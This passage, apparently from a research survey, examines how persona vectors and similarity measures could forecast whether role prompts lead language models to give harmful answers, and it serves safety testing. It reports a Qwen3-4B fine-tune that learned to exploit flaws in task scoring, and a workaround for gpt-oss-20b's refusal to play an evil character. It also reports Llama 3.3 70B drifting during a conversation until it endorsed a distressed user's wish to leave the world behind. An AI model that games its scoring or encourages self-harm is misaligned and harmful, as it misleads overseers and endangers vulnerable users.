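The first two rows come from *Steering at the Source* (2026), which compares persona vectors from one layer to the next, and the third and fourth come from Zeng and colleagues. The best layer can also depend on the trait. Following earlier studies, Tang and colleagues used layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B for sycophancy but layer 16 for hallucination.

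These reasons concern steering, stability or convenience, and none is evidence that a layer is good for forecasting. Lu and colleagues measured at the middle layer, but their interventions to keep models near the assistant worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Searching for the best steering layer is also slow. Zeng and colleagues needed roughly 10 to 13 hours on one GPU per trait to test every combination of layer and strength in full, so they also propose a screen that needs less compute. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* averages over a band of middle layers to depend less on any single one. That seems the most sensible default for a test of persona distance, because the experimenter can fix the band before seeing which prompts elicit unsafe behaviour.

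### Choosing the token position

Zhong and Li extracted vectors at three positions: the last token of the prompt, the first token of the answer, and the average over the whole answer. They used the last prompt token in their experiments because it captures the model's state before the answer begins. *SYNC* (2026) justifies averaging by arguing that the whole response, not any single token, carries a persona. An average over hundreds of tokens should also be less noisy than a vector from one token.

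The two positions can be combined, because the reference vector and the new prompt don't have to use the same one. An experimenter can build the vector once from complete answers and then project each new prompt's last token onto it. Lambert describes this as a way of monitoring a model: the projection predicts how strongly the coming response will show the trait, and a developer can flag the prompt before the model writes a word. Whether a forecast is possible therefore depends on where the experimenter reads the new prompt:

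| Reading taken from the new prompt | What the model writes first | Is it a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | Nothing | Yes, before any text |
| First token of the answer | One token | Yes, almost before any text |
| Average over an answer to a harmless question | One harmless answer | Yes, before any harmful answer |
| Average over an answer to a harmful request | The answer itself | No |

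In a chat model, the last tokens of the prompt are usually fixed markers that open the assistant's turn. These markers are the same for every persona, but their activations carry information about it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes a version of Qwen3-4B that learned during fine-tuning to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. Replacing its activations at those markers in one middle layer with the original model's made the behaviour less common. The replaced activations had therefore helped cause the behaviour, so activations at the last prompt token have a reasonable chance of predicting it.

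The forecast that needs the least compute runs the model once over the prompt and generates no text. Its weakness is that the persona vector is built from answers, while the activation compared with it is read before any answer exists. Building the vector at the last prompt token as well removes this mismatch, but the vector may then partly encode the wording of the instructions used to produce it.

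### When the model won't play the villain

Both recipes need the model to play the harmful character, and some models refuse. Zeng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wouldn't produce any positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. That left *D*⁺ empty, so the formula for the vector had nothing to average. Their other model, Qwen3-8B, produced the examples without trouble. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes a transcript in which Google's Gemma-3-27B, told to play a sadist, also declines and replies that it is a harmless AI assistant.

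A model's refusal to play harmful characters is the most serious failure for persona distance, because it removes the reference that the method depends on. It is also easy to miss in the role recipe, which drops any character with fewer than ten usable answers from the data. Partial refusal may be even worse. If a model plays only mild versions of a villain, the resulting vector looks normal but represents pettiness more than serious harm.

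Zeng and colleagues got round the refusals by using a publicly available version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to put completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. The usual method of building a vector worked on this version, whose answers averaged 55.6 out of 100 for evil under the positive instructions and 3.8 under the negative ones. When they added the resulting vector to the activations of the original model, its answers averaged up to 61.6. The standard deviation was 44.4, as many answers were extreme and many others hardly evil. Some of the remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning, which identified that it was heading towards harmful content and then changed course.

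The original model therefore responds to a direction that it would not produce on its own. But gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers, and Zeng and colleagues did not run the same test with random vectors of equal length. They acknowledge that the result doesn't identify a unique direction for harmfulness. It also doesn't show whether ordinary prompts that lead to harmful answers move the original model along the borrowed vector, which a forecast would require.

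Borrowing a vector from another model assumes that the two models share a coordinate system, which is plausible for a model and its fine-tuned copy but not for models trained separately. It also assumes that fine-tuning roughly preserved the vector's direction and that "evil" covers the same behaviour in both models. Trait vectors are better suited to borrowing than role vectors because they are differences between activations. If fine-tuning added the same shift *s* to every activation, the shift would cancel in a trait vector, since (*m*⁺ + *s*) − (*m*⁻ + *s*) = *m*⁺ − *m*⁻. It would not cancel in a role vector, so every distance measured from a borrowed role vector would be wrong.

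The best evidence on whether directions survive further training comes from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who extracted vectors from intermediate versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. Vectors extracted after 0.22% of pre-training, for traits including evil, could still steer the finished chat model. But in a second model, Apertus-8B, "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy from the same period mostly kept working.

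The earliest usable OLMo vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pre-training, so a vector can evidently steer a model while pointing well away from the model's own version of the trait. This is a problem for measuring distance, because a prompt that moved the model one unit along the true direction would change the score by only 0.3, and unrelated differences between prompts could easily change it more. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a borrowed vector will give useful distances.

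If a model refuses to play a villain, another option is to run villainous answers from elsewhere through it and record its own activations. Lu and colleagues did something similar with Gemma 2 27B, running the chat version's answers through the base version, the model before post-training. The top three components of the base model's persona space closely matched those of the chat model, with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. A model's activations can evidently reflect a character even when the model didn't write the character's lines. However, the Gemma result doesn't show that a safety-trained model processes villainous lines in the same way as it would if it were playing the villain.

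A tester can also avoid the problem by choosing a harmful reference persona that the model will play, and the careless persona is an obvious candidate.

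## Measuring how similar two personas are

An experimenter represents the reference persona and a new prompt as two lists of several thousand numbers, and needs to turn them into one similarity score. Several formulas do this, and they can rank two prompts differently by closeness to the harmful reference. The experimenter should therefore choose the formula before seeing any attack success rates.

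### Four measures

Let *x* be the activation for the new prompt, *h* the activation for the harmful reference persona and *μ* the mean activation over many personas. The difference *v* = *h* − *μ* points from the average persona towards the harmful one. A trait vector can replace *v*. The dot product *a*·*b* multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The length ‖*a*‖ is the square root of *a*·*a*.

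| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | (*x* − *μ*)·*v* / ‖*v*‖ | All movement perpendicular to *v* |
| Centred cosine | (*x* − *μ*)·*v* / (‖*x* − *μ*‖ ‖*v*‖) | How far *x* is from the mean |
| Euclidean distance | ‖*x* − *h*‖ | How much each direction normally varies |
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(*x* − *h*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *h*)] | The raw size of each direction |

The projection is the centred cosine multiplied by ‖*x* − *μ*‖, the prompt's distance from the mean, so the two measures can rank prompts differently only when those distances differ.

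Both distances also do not distinguish a prompt that falls short of the reference from one that goes beyond it. If the average persona *μ* is at (10, 0, 0) and the villain reference *h* is at (10, 2, 0), an exaggerated villain at (10, 6, 0) is 4 units from *h*, while the average persona is 2 units away, so the average persona would count as more villainous by Euclidean distance.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines Mahalanobis distance as Euclidean distance after a rescaling that evens out the noise. The rescaling uses the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the rescaling divides the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation.

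Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. When it is estimated from 25 personas in 4,096 dimensions, Σ has no inverse. The usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, generally puts every pair of personas at exactly the same distance, so the measure can't be used to tell which are similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves a related result about similarity measures that stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the representations. Such a measure gives the same answer for all representations with at least as many dimensions as examples, provided the examples are linearly independent. A tester can avoid the problem by first reducing the activations to a few dimensions, or by estimating Σ from thousands of other prompts.

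### A worked example

Suppose again that the common mean is (10, 0, 0) and the harmful persona is (10, 2, 0). The large first coordinate is common to every persona, and the second is the one that separates the harmful persona from the average. Three candidate prompts produce these activations:

- **Opposed:** (10, −1, 0), which moves away from the harmful persona.
- **Mild:** (10, 1, 0), which moves halfway towards it.
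- **Strong:** (10, 4, 8), which moves twice as far as the harmful persona in the second coordinate, and further still in the third.

The raw cosine, with no mean subtracted, between the opposed candidate and the harmful persona is

(10×10 − 1×2) / (√101 × √104) = 98 / 102.5 = 0.956

This looks like a close match. Subtracting the mean leaves (0, −1, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which point in opposite directions, so the centred cosine is −1. For the strong candidate, subtracting the mean leaves (0, 4, 8), and the centred cosine is

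(4×2) / (√80 × 2) = 8 / 17.9 = 0.447

Its projection is 4, the distance it moved along the second coordinate. For the Mahalanobis row below, we assume the coordinates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 in the second and 4 in the third.

| Measure | Opposed | Mild | Strong | Nearest to the harmful persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.956 | 0.995 | 0.789 | Mild |
| Centred cosine | −1 | 1 | 0.447 | Mild |
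| Projection | −1 | 1 | 4 | Strong |
| Euclidean distance | 3 | 1 | 8.25 | Mild |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | Mild |

Centred cosine and projection rank the mild and strong candidates in opposite orders. Which ranking is right depends on what the third coordinate reflects. If it reflects something irrelevant, such as a liking for long sentences, the strong candidate is probably the most dangerous of the three and projection is the better measure. If it reflects a change that stops the model from giving usable answers, the low cosine is a useful warning. The experimenter can't tell which is true from the geometry alone and has to check each measure against behaviour.

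The strong candidate is much further away than the opposed one by Euclidean distance, but closer by Mahalanobis distance, because a gap of 8 is only two standard deviations in a coordinate that varies so much.

Centred cosine also depends on what the experimenter subtracts. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of all their role vectors, but one could instead subtract the default assistant's activation. If the assistant were at (10, 0, 4), subtracting its activation would give cosines of 0.76 for the opposed candidate and −0.32 for the strong one. The two distances would not change, and projections onto a fixed *v* would all shift by the same amount, so their order would stay the same.

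### Known faults of cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and similar systems use to represent sentences. Its faults were well known before persona vectors existed. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, traces one line of criticism to Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that vectors from two early language models lay in a narrow cone, so even random pairs had high cosine similarity.

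Parupudi's study compares 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven sets of sentence pairs. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance, and the cosine similarity between two random sentences averages 0.996. Nine of the models were "crowded", meaning that one coordinate held over 1% of their variance. On those models, the best alternative measure had a rank correlation with the labels 0.055 higher than cosine's. On the other ten, the gain was only 0.001. The crowded group included Qwen2.5-7B and other ordinary language models, which resemble the models in persona experiments more than purpose-built embedding models do.

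To test the cause, Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance. On the crowded models, cosine's average rank correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank the advantage by only about 10%.

Applying this fix to personas would be risky because it would remove the direction with the most variance among role vectors. That direction closely resembles the Assistant Axis and carries information that helps to predict harmful answers. Parupudi saw a milder version of this problem on the ten well-spread models, where removing the top directions made cosine similarity slightly worse because those directions carried real information.

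Subtracting the mean is safer, but it removes only what is constant across personas. A coordinate that varies widely between personas still dominates the cosine. Pearson correlation doesn't fix this, because it subtracts each vector's own average over its coordinates, not the average persona. In the worked example, the correlation between the opposed candidate and the harmful persona is 0.96, about the same as the raw cosine. Parupudi likewise found that cosine and correlation gave almost identical rankings. The measure that did best on crowded models ranks each vector's coordinates by size and compares those ranks, so one huge coordinate counts only as the largest.

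**Scaling.** *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a different objection, based on simple linear models that recommend items such as films. These models give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. Doubling one coordinate in every item vector and halving it in every user vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between items. One common training method leaves this scale undetermined, so the cosines are arbitrary. In an extreme case, a permissible rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

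A trained language model has fixed activations, so the cosines between them are well defined. But later layers multiply each coordinate by learned weights, so a coordinate with large values may have little effect on what the model writes. Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

**Choice of inner product.** Rescaling the coordinates is one way of changing the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors together. The general form of cosine is

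cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀ*Mb* / √(*a*ᵀ*Ma* × *b*ᵀ*Mb*)

where the matrix *M* sets how much each direction counts. Ordinary cosine gives every coordinate equal weight. Setting *M* to Σ⁻¹, as Mahalanobis distance does, raises the strong candidate's centred cosine in the worked example from 0.447 to 0.894.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues defend ordinary cosine for comparing steering vectors. They accept that it is problematic when concepts aren't linear, but cite evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions. This is a fair defence of treating personas as vectors, but it doesn't justify equal weights, because a concept can be a direction under any choice of *M*, while the angle between two directions depends on that choice.

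### When the wording makes vectors look similar

The same study includes a similarity that had little to do with personas. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built their vectors from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the speaker looks for evidence to support their beliefs. They fixed the model's answer at "Yes" or "No" and took the difference in activations. They randomised which answer was labelled (A) and which (B) so the letter would not affect the result.

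The altruistic vector pointed towards answering "Yes" and the reversed selfish vector towards answering "No", although the two should be similar because "altruistic" and "not selfish" mean nearly the same thing. Across all such vectors, those built towards "Yes" had higher cosines with one another than with those built towards "No", whatever the persona. This produced a checkerboard on a chart that alternated the two types. The pattern appeared in early layers, was stronger in the middle ones and weakened only slightly near the end. It was therefore prominent at layer 13, where steering had the largest effect.

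Vectors for refusing and for fulfilling requests had a similar problem. Although these behaviours are opposites, the vectors' cosine similarity was very high up to layer 7, fell until about layer 15, and then rose again. The researchers attribute the early similarity to shared wording and the later rise to both vectors pointing towards the answer "Yes".

Shared wording can make the vectors for unrelated traits look similar. Suppose each vector is the sum of a trait part of length 1 and a wording part of length 2, with the trait parts orthogonal to each other and to the wording parts. Two vectors with unrelated traits but the same wording part then have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If every vector contains the same wording part, subtracting the mean vector removes it. But if half the vectors lean towards "Yes" and the other half towards "No", the wording parts cancel in the mean, so subtracting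 it doesn't remove them.

It is better to keep the wording the same. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared only vectors in which "Yes" matched the behaviour, the early layers showed no grouping by persona. In the middle layers, users who made the model more likely to refuse began to separate from users who made it less likely, and the two groups were distinct by layer 27, so some of the geometry did reflect the personas. Wording can also affect comparisons between system prompts, since prompts that share a template, length or tone may have similar activations for that reason alone. A tester can check for this by writing prompts for harmless characters in the same style as the harmful reference prompt and measuring how similar their activations are to the reference's.

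### Comparing whole sets of representations

Two other well-known methods compare sets of activations instead of individual vectors. One is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. Researchers show someone a series of pictures, record the pattern of brain activity for each, and compute how much each pair of patterns differs. They put these differences in a square table, with zeros on the diagonal, which they can compare with a table for the same pictures from another brain region, a computer model or people's judgements of similarity.

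The 2013 review *Representational geometry* explains that comparing distances between representations avoids the need to match individual neurons between brains. Neurons are also hard to match between separately trained language models, but a tester can still check whether both models represent the pirate persona as closer to the smuggler than to the nurse.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes the same kind of comparison using dot products. Let each row of *X* be the activation for one of *n* examples, and let *Y* hold a second set of activations for the same examples. After subtracting the mean of each column, the researcher computes the tables *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, which contain the dot product of every pair of examples. Then

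CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs *i*, *j*. This is the cosine between the two tables. It doesn't change if someone rotates either set of activations or multiplies the whole set by a constant. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier measures had failed to do. More recently, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used it to compare 14 language models with one another.

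CKA can't score a single prompt, because subtracting the mean from one example leaves only zeros and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. With two different examples, the score is always 1.

CKA is unsuitable for measuring persona distance, even with more examples, because it ignores any constant shift in activations. Suppose a tester asks a model 40 questions, first while it plays the neutral assistant and then while it plays a villain, and playing the villain adds the same vector to all 40 activations. CKA subtracts the mean activation from each set, which removes that vector, so the similarity is exactly 1. A persona vector estimates this kind of constant shift. CKA would detect a persona only if it changed how the activations for different questions relate to one another.

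CKA can overstate similarity even when comparing models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of examples, adding dimensions pushes the estimate towards 1 whatever the true similarity. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so each example resembles only itself and the two tables of similarities that CKA compares look alike. With 25 personas and 4,096 independent dimensions, two sets of random numbers would score about 0.99. The problem is smaller for real activations, which vary in fewer independent ways. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a corrected version of CKA largely removes the false similarity.

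CKA is also sensitive to outliers. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving one example far enough can give two otherwise identical sets a low CKA. The paper also cites earlier work in which CKA barely changed when low-variance directions were removed, even when classifiers relied on them. This matters for safety because harmfulness seems to explain little of the variation among characters. Two models could have a high CKA over hundreds of roles and still differ in which ones are dangerous.

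### Testing similarity against behaviour

RSA is more useful for checking whether personas that are close in activation space also behave alike. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison for colours. At each layer, it uses CKA to compare a model's table of similarities between colours with a table of how similar the colours look to people.

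For personas, the second table has to measure behaviour. The simplest version uses differences in attack success rate. For four of the characters that Li and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B, the differences in percentage points are:

| | Careless | Anxious | Disagreeable | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0 | 10.1 | 30.1 | 38.7 |
| Anxious | 10.1 | 0 | 20.0 | 28.6 |
| Disagreeable | 30.1 | 20.0 | 0 | 8.6 |
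| Kind | 38.7 | 28.6 | 8.6 | 0 |

The tester would make a matching table of persona distances and correlate the six values above the diagonal in one table with the corresponding six in the other. Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks, since there is usually no reason to expect a straight-line relationship. If many pairs are tied, as they would be if several personas never gave an unsafe answer, they recommend a rank correlation called Kendall's τ_A.

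A table based on success rates can miss differences between personas. If two personas each give unsafe answers to 10% of requests, the difference in their rates is zero, even if one helps only with fraud and the other only with malware. Counting the requests on which the two get different verdicts would give 20%. This is a better measure of behaviour, but it needs enough samples per request to keep chance differences small.

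The full set of 25 characters gives 300 pairs, but these are not 300 independent observations, because each character appears in 24 of them. The standard solution is a permutation test. The tester shuffles the characters' names in one table, moving rows and columns together, recomputes the correlation and repeats this *K* times. The p-value, in the form that *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) uses for CKA, is

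*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real tables) / (*K* + 1)

With 1,000 shuffles, the lowest possible value is about 0.001.

Passing this test is limited evidence for the hypothesis, because only 24 of the 300 pairs include the harmful reference, and a forecast would use only those pairs. The overall correlation could be high because the model separates cautious characters from talkative ones, even if distance from the harmful persona predicts nothing.

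### Curved distances

All the measures so far that score a single prompt treat activation space as flat. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue in *PersonaManifold* that personas lie on a curved surface within it. A straight line between two personas may then pass through activations that no real persona produces, much as a straight line between two cities passes through the Earth. Distance along the surface may therefore be a better measure of how far apart two personas are.

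The researchers gave three open models about 2,000 system prompts, 1,500 from a public collection of personas and 500 describing literary characters. Each persona answered 40 questions about everyday situations. For each question, they took the activation at the last token of the answer and subtracted the activation under a neutral prompt. They averaged the results and reduced them to between 200 and 500 dimensions. They estimate that the personas vary in only about 15 to 23 independent ways within that space.

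To measure distance along the surface, they linked each persona to its nearest neighbours. Each link's length is a local Mahalanobis distance, so a step counts as longer if it goes in a direction where nearby personas differ little. The geodesic distance between any two personas is the length of the shortest path through these links.

The test compared these distances with the models' behaviour. Every persona answered a separate set of 150 questions on matters such as moral choices and attitudes to risk. A formula scored how similarly two personas behaved by combining their agreement on the multiple-choice questions with the similarity in the text of their open answers. The researchers used these scores to make 10,000 triplets, each with one persona, another that behaved similarly to it and a third that behaved very differently. A distance measure succeeds on a triplet if it places the similar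 persona closer to the first than the different one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Distance measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Euclidean | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Shortest path, ordinary link lengths | 65.8% | 65.1% | 64.3% |
| Geodesic | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Curved distances beat straight-line (Euclidean) distances by 5 to 6 percentage points on all three models. Most of the gain came from pairs where the two measures differed most. On Llama, the gain was 11.7 points for the quarter of pairs with the most indirect paths and 1.4 points for the quarter with the straightest. The gain was also larger for fictional characters (8.3 points) than for professionals (5.3), which could matter if the harmful reference persona is a fictional villain.

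Six psychology students read the personas' answers for 200 of the triplets and judged which of the other two personas behaved more like the first. They agreed with the automatic labels 86.1% of the time. This is good support for the labels, but the distances were scored against the formula rather than against human judgements.

Geodesic distance may owe part of its gain to tuning, because it has more settings to tune than cosine or Euclidean distance, and Xu and colleagues chose the layer and other settings by their triplet scores on 200 held-out personas. But changing the number of neighbours lowered its score by at most 1.3 points, so tuning that setting can't explain most of the difference.

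The low overall scores are more concerning. The triplets were meant to be easy, since the similar persona came from the closest 5% in behaviour and the different one from the furthest 20%. Geodesic distance still gave the wrong answer for about a third of them. A tester comparing system prompts that differ only slightly should expect more errors.

Geodesic distance also needs a large collection of personas for each model, while a single projection needs only a reference vector. Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance by more than 2 points without any network of links, so it is a reasonable compromise when there are enough personas to estimate Σ. But none of the 150 questions was a harmful request, so the ranking of measures might differ for attack success rates.

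## Does distance predict harmful answers to role prompts?

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues made an early attempt to predict refusals from the geometry of persona vectors. Each of their vectors represents a type of user, as inferred by the model. They built a refusal vector by the same method and measured its cosine similarity with each persona vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 13B. The similarity was 0.88 for a selfish user, 0.76 for a power-seeking one and 0.74 for an unlawful one. They concluded that the geometry of a persona vector is enough to predict its effect on refusal.

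The sign may seem surprising, because a model playing a criminal imitates someone who would happily answer harmful requests, and so tends to be more likely to answer them itself. But here the trait belongs to the user, and a model that takes its user for a criminal has a reason to refuse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they subtracted the "selfish user" vector and had the model describe the motives behind harmful requests, it described more innocent motives. For a request about selling products that resemble famous brands, it described a user who wanted to avoid plagiarism.

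Prompts should therefore get safer answers when they score close to a harmful *user* and more dangerous answers when they score close to a harmful *character*. The word "unlawful" could label either vector, so a tester has to check whether the underlying text describes the user or the character.

There is little evidence that the cosines predict anything. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used only 100 requests, and the model answered 39 of them without any intervention. The table compares the cosines with the effects of subtracting each vector and of adding statements about the user, or instructions to refuse, before the request.

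| Vector | Cosine with refusal | Answered after subtracting the vector | Answered with statements in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal itself | 1 | 42% | 25% |
| Selfish user | 0.88 | 53% | 27% |
| Power-seeking user | 0.76 | 42% | 26% |
| Unlawful user | 0.74 | 48% | 13% |

Subtracting a vector that resembles refusal should make the model answer more often, and the selfish vector fits this prediction well. But subtracting the refusal vector itself had less effect than subtracting the selfish or unlawful one. In the last column, the unlawful user has the lowest cosine of the three and reduces answers the most. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since a rate near 40% on 100 requests has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

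The paper gives individual cosines for only these three personas, although it studied more than twenty, and it gives no correlation between cosine and response rate. Three personas can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. A preliminary run on Google's Gemma 7B also had exceptions. The model answered 79% of requests when the power-seeking vector was added and 58% when it was subtracted, the opposite of the expected effect. A control vector for users who prefer coffee to tea produced nearly the same gap.

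### The test with 275 roles

Lu and colleagues ran the closest direct test of the hypothesis, in which a model answered a harmless question in character and then a harmful one. They combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges. They then followed each exchange with each of 440 harmful questions, such as one about strategies for a successful ransomware attack, for a total of 1.21 million second answers. A judge labelled these answers, and the harmful rate of an opening exchange is the share of its 440 answers that were labelled harmful.

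The projection of the first answer onto the Assistant Axis correlated with this rate at 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the assistant therefore explained only 15% to 27% of the variance in harmfulness.

Sampling noise can't explain much of the remainder, because with 440 questions the standard error of each harmful rate is at most 2.4 percentage points. The correlation of 0.39 is also unlikely to be a fluke. The 2,750 exchanges are not independent, because ten share each role, but even if we conservatively count only 275 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.29 to 0.49.

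The correlation may understate how useful the score is for prompts near the assistant end of the scale. Lu and colleagues report that exchanges near that end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those far from it led to a mixture of harmful and harmless ones. They interpret this to mean that leaving the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not certain. A developer could use the score to approve prompts that stay near the assistant, and spend most of the sampling budget on the others. How well this would work depends on how many dangerous prompts it would approve, which the paper doesn't report.

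Distance from the default assistant may miss some harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues found that "calm" is among the traits most similar to the default assistant in Gemma 2 27B, yet a calm, manipulative character that Li and colleagues tested on Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers 52.3% of the time. That prompt would be a serious counterexample if it fell near the assistant on the axis, but neither paper measured its position, and the two models are from different generations.

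The 440 questions were also plain requests, with no attack method added. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* compared five personas across seven models and three attacks, and found that a persona's effect depends on the model and the attack. A projection that predicts the rate of harmful answers to plain questions could therefore fail when someone uses an attack method.

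A threshold may also not carry over to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) builds a vector from the difference between the default assistant and five characters far from it. The vector's cosine similarity with the English version averages 0.918 in languages with plenty of training data and 0.713 in those with little. The vector is also about half as long in the second group (8.85, compared with 17.47), so the assistant and the other characters are closer together. The same score could then indicate a small departure from the assistant in English and a large one in a language with little data.

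### Reading the first answer instead of the prompt

Lu and colleagues took their score from a harmless answer that the model had already written, so the score depends on more than the system prompt. By the end of that first answer, the model has either taken on the role or declined it, and the activations can reflect which it did. A score taken at the last token of the prompt might be worse at predicting the later rate of harmful answers.

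The score can also go out of date during a conversation. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues ran long conversations between each model and a simulated user, with no system prompt. They used a small language model to turn 15,000 user messages into vectors representing their meaning, then fitted a regression on these vectors to predict where the next answer would fall on the Assistant Axis. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position.

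For example, in one conversation they told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection started far from the assistant. As the user asked for ordinary explanations and how-to advice, the projection drifted back into the assistant's range. Qwen then refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently given unethical information earlier in the conversation. By that point, a score from the first answer would have overestimated the risk.

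Models can also drift away from the assistant during a conversation, which is a problem for any method that scores each system prompt once. When simulated users wanted help with code, the models stayed near the assistant. When they discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models moved steadily away, although no prompt had assigned a role. In one such conversation, which had no system prompt to score, Llama 3.3 70B ended up endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

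If the text of a message predicts most of the variation in the projection, as the regression suggests, the text of a role prompt might predict much of it too, without access to the model's activations. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the projection predicts harmful answers better than the wording of the role prompt does. A person who read the 275 role names and rated how dangerous each one sounded might predict harmful answers quite well.

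### Angel and demon

The demon gives harmful answers more often than the angel, but both are about equally far from the assistant along the axis and differ only in other directions, so the projection can't separate them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a second direction measures malice. The assistant might be at (0, 0), the angel at (6, −3) and the demon at (6, 3), with the first number measuring distance from the assistant along the axis. A score based on the first number ties the angel with the demon. Adding a harmful reference persona, such as another malicious character, supplies the second number and breaks the tie. The simplest combined prediction would be

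harmful rate = *a* + *b* × (distance from the assistant) + *c* × (closeness to the harmful reference)

where the tester estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from prompts with known harmful rates. If Lu and colleagues are right that leaving the assistant persona only makes harmful traits possible, malice may matter little until the model has moved some distance. Multiplying the two scores might then predict better than adding them.

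Lu and colleagues did not test a harmful persona, such as a demon, as the reference point. They already have a vector and a set of harmful-answer rates for nearly every role, so this test would need no new answers from the model. The analysis would have to leave out the reference character and closely related ones, because otherwise part of the result would come from using a character to predict its own behaviour.

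The closest experiments each lack part of this test. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* takes its measurements on an "evil" vector from the same answers it tries to explain. *Persona Vectors in Games* compares several prompts with one trait vector. It placed five prefixes that encourage altruism and five that encourage self-interest before six economic games, and sampled 50 answers for each combination. Within a given game, the altruistic prefixes produced answers that projected further onto an altruism vector and that a judge rated as more altruistic. This gives some support to the general idea that prompts leave measurable traces, but the activations again came from the answers being judged, and selfish play in a game is very different from helping with fraud.

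The same experiment also gives a reason not to use a good character as a substitute for a bad one. The altruism vector picked up altruistic behaviour better than selfish behaviour, possibly because the model was already selfish by default, or because selfishness is not simply the reverse of altruism in activation space. If the second explanation is right, distance from an angel would be a poor measure of closeness to a demon, and the tester would have to build the harmful reference directly. That isn't always possible with the standard method, as Zeng and colleagues found when gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil character.

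### A refusal direction that fails on prompts

The 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues is a useful later check because it reports both attack success rates for 25 characters set by system prompts and some geometric measurements. The researchers built vectors for the Big Five personality traits and compared each with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector for conscientiousness pointed most strongly away from refusal, and the only one that pointed towards it was the vector for neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious.

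This would predict that careless characters are fairly safe, because carelessness is the opposite of conscientiousness. The steering results roughly match that prediction. When Li and colleagues matched the strength of the steering to that of the prompts, the careless character gave unsafe answers 29.5% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the conscientious and agreeable one.

System prompts produced the opposite pattern. The careless character was the most dangerous single-trait character, at 41.4%, while the conscientious and agreeable one was among the safest. Someone who used the refusal direction to decide which system prompts to check first would have started with the safer ones.

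The activations help to explain the mismatch. Li and colleagues compared two kinds of character prompt, one with only a description and one that also included example dialogues. At the layers most important for safety, the two kinds produced activations with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.92. Steering towards the same characters produced activations whose cosine similarity to the prompted ones was only 0.11 to 0.20. A prompt may therefore barely shift the activations along the trait vector for the same character.

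This result counts against predicting a prompt's effect from the angle between two vectors, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed to do for steering. It is weaker evidence against persona distance, which is calculated from the activations the prompt itself produces. Li and colleagues recommend their own measure, the refusal cosine, only as a preliminary check for a particular model, and say it has clear predictive value only for single-trait characters on Llama.

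### Holding the model near the assistant

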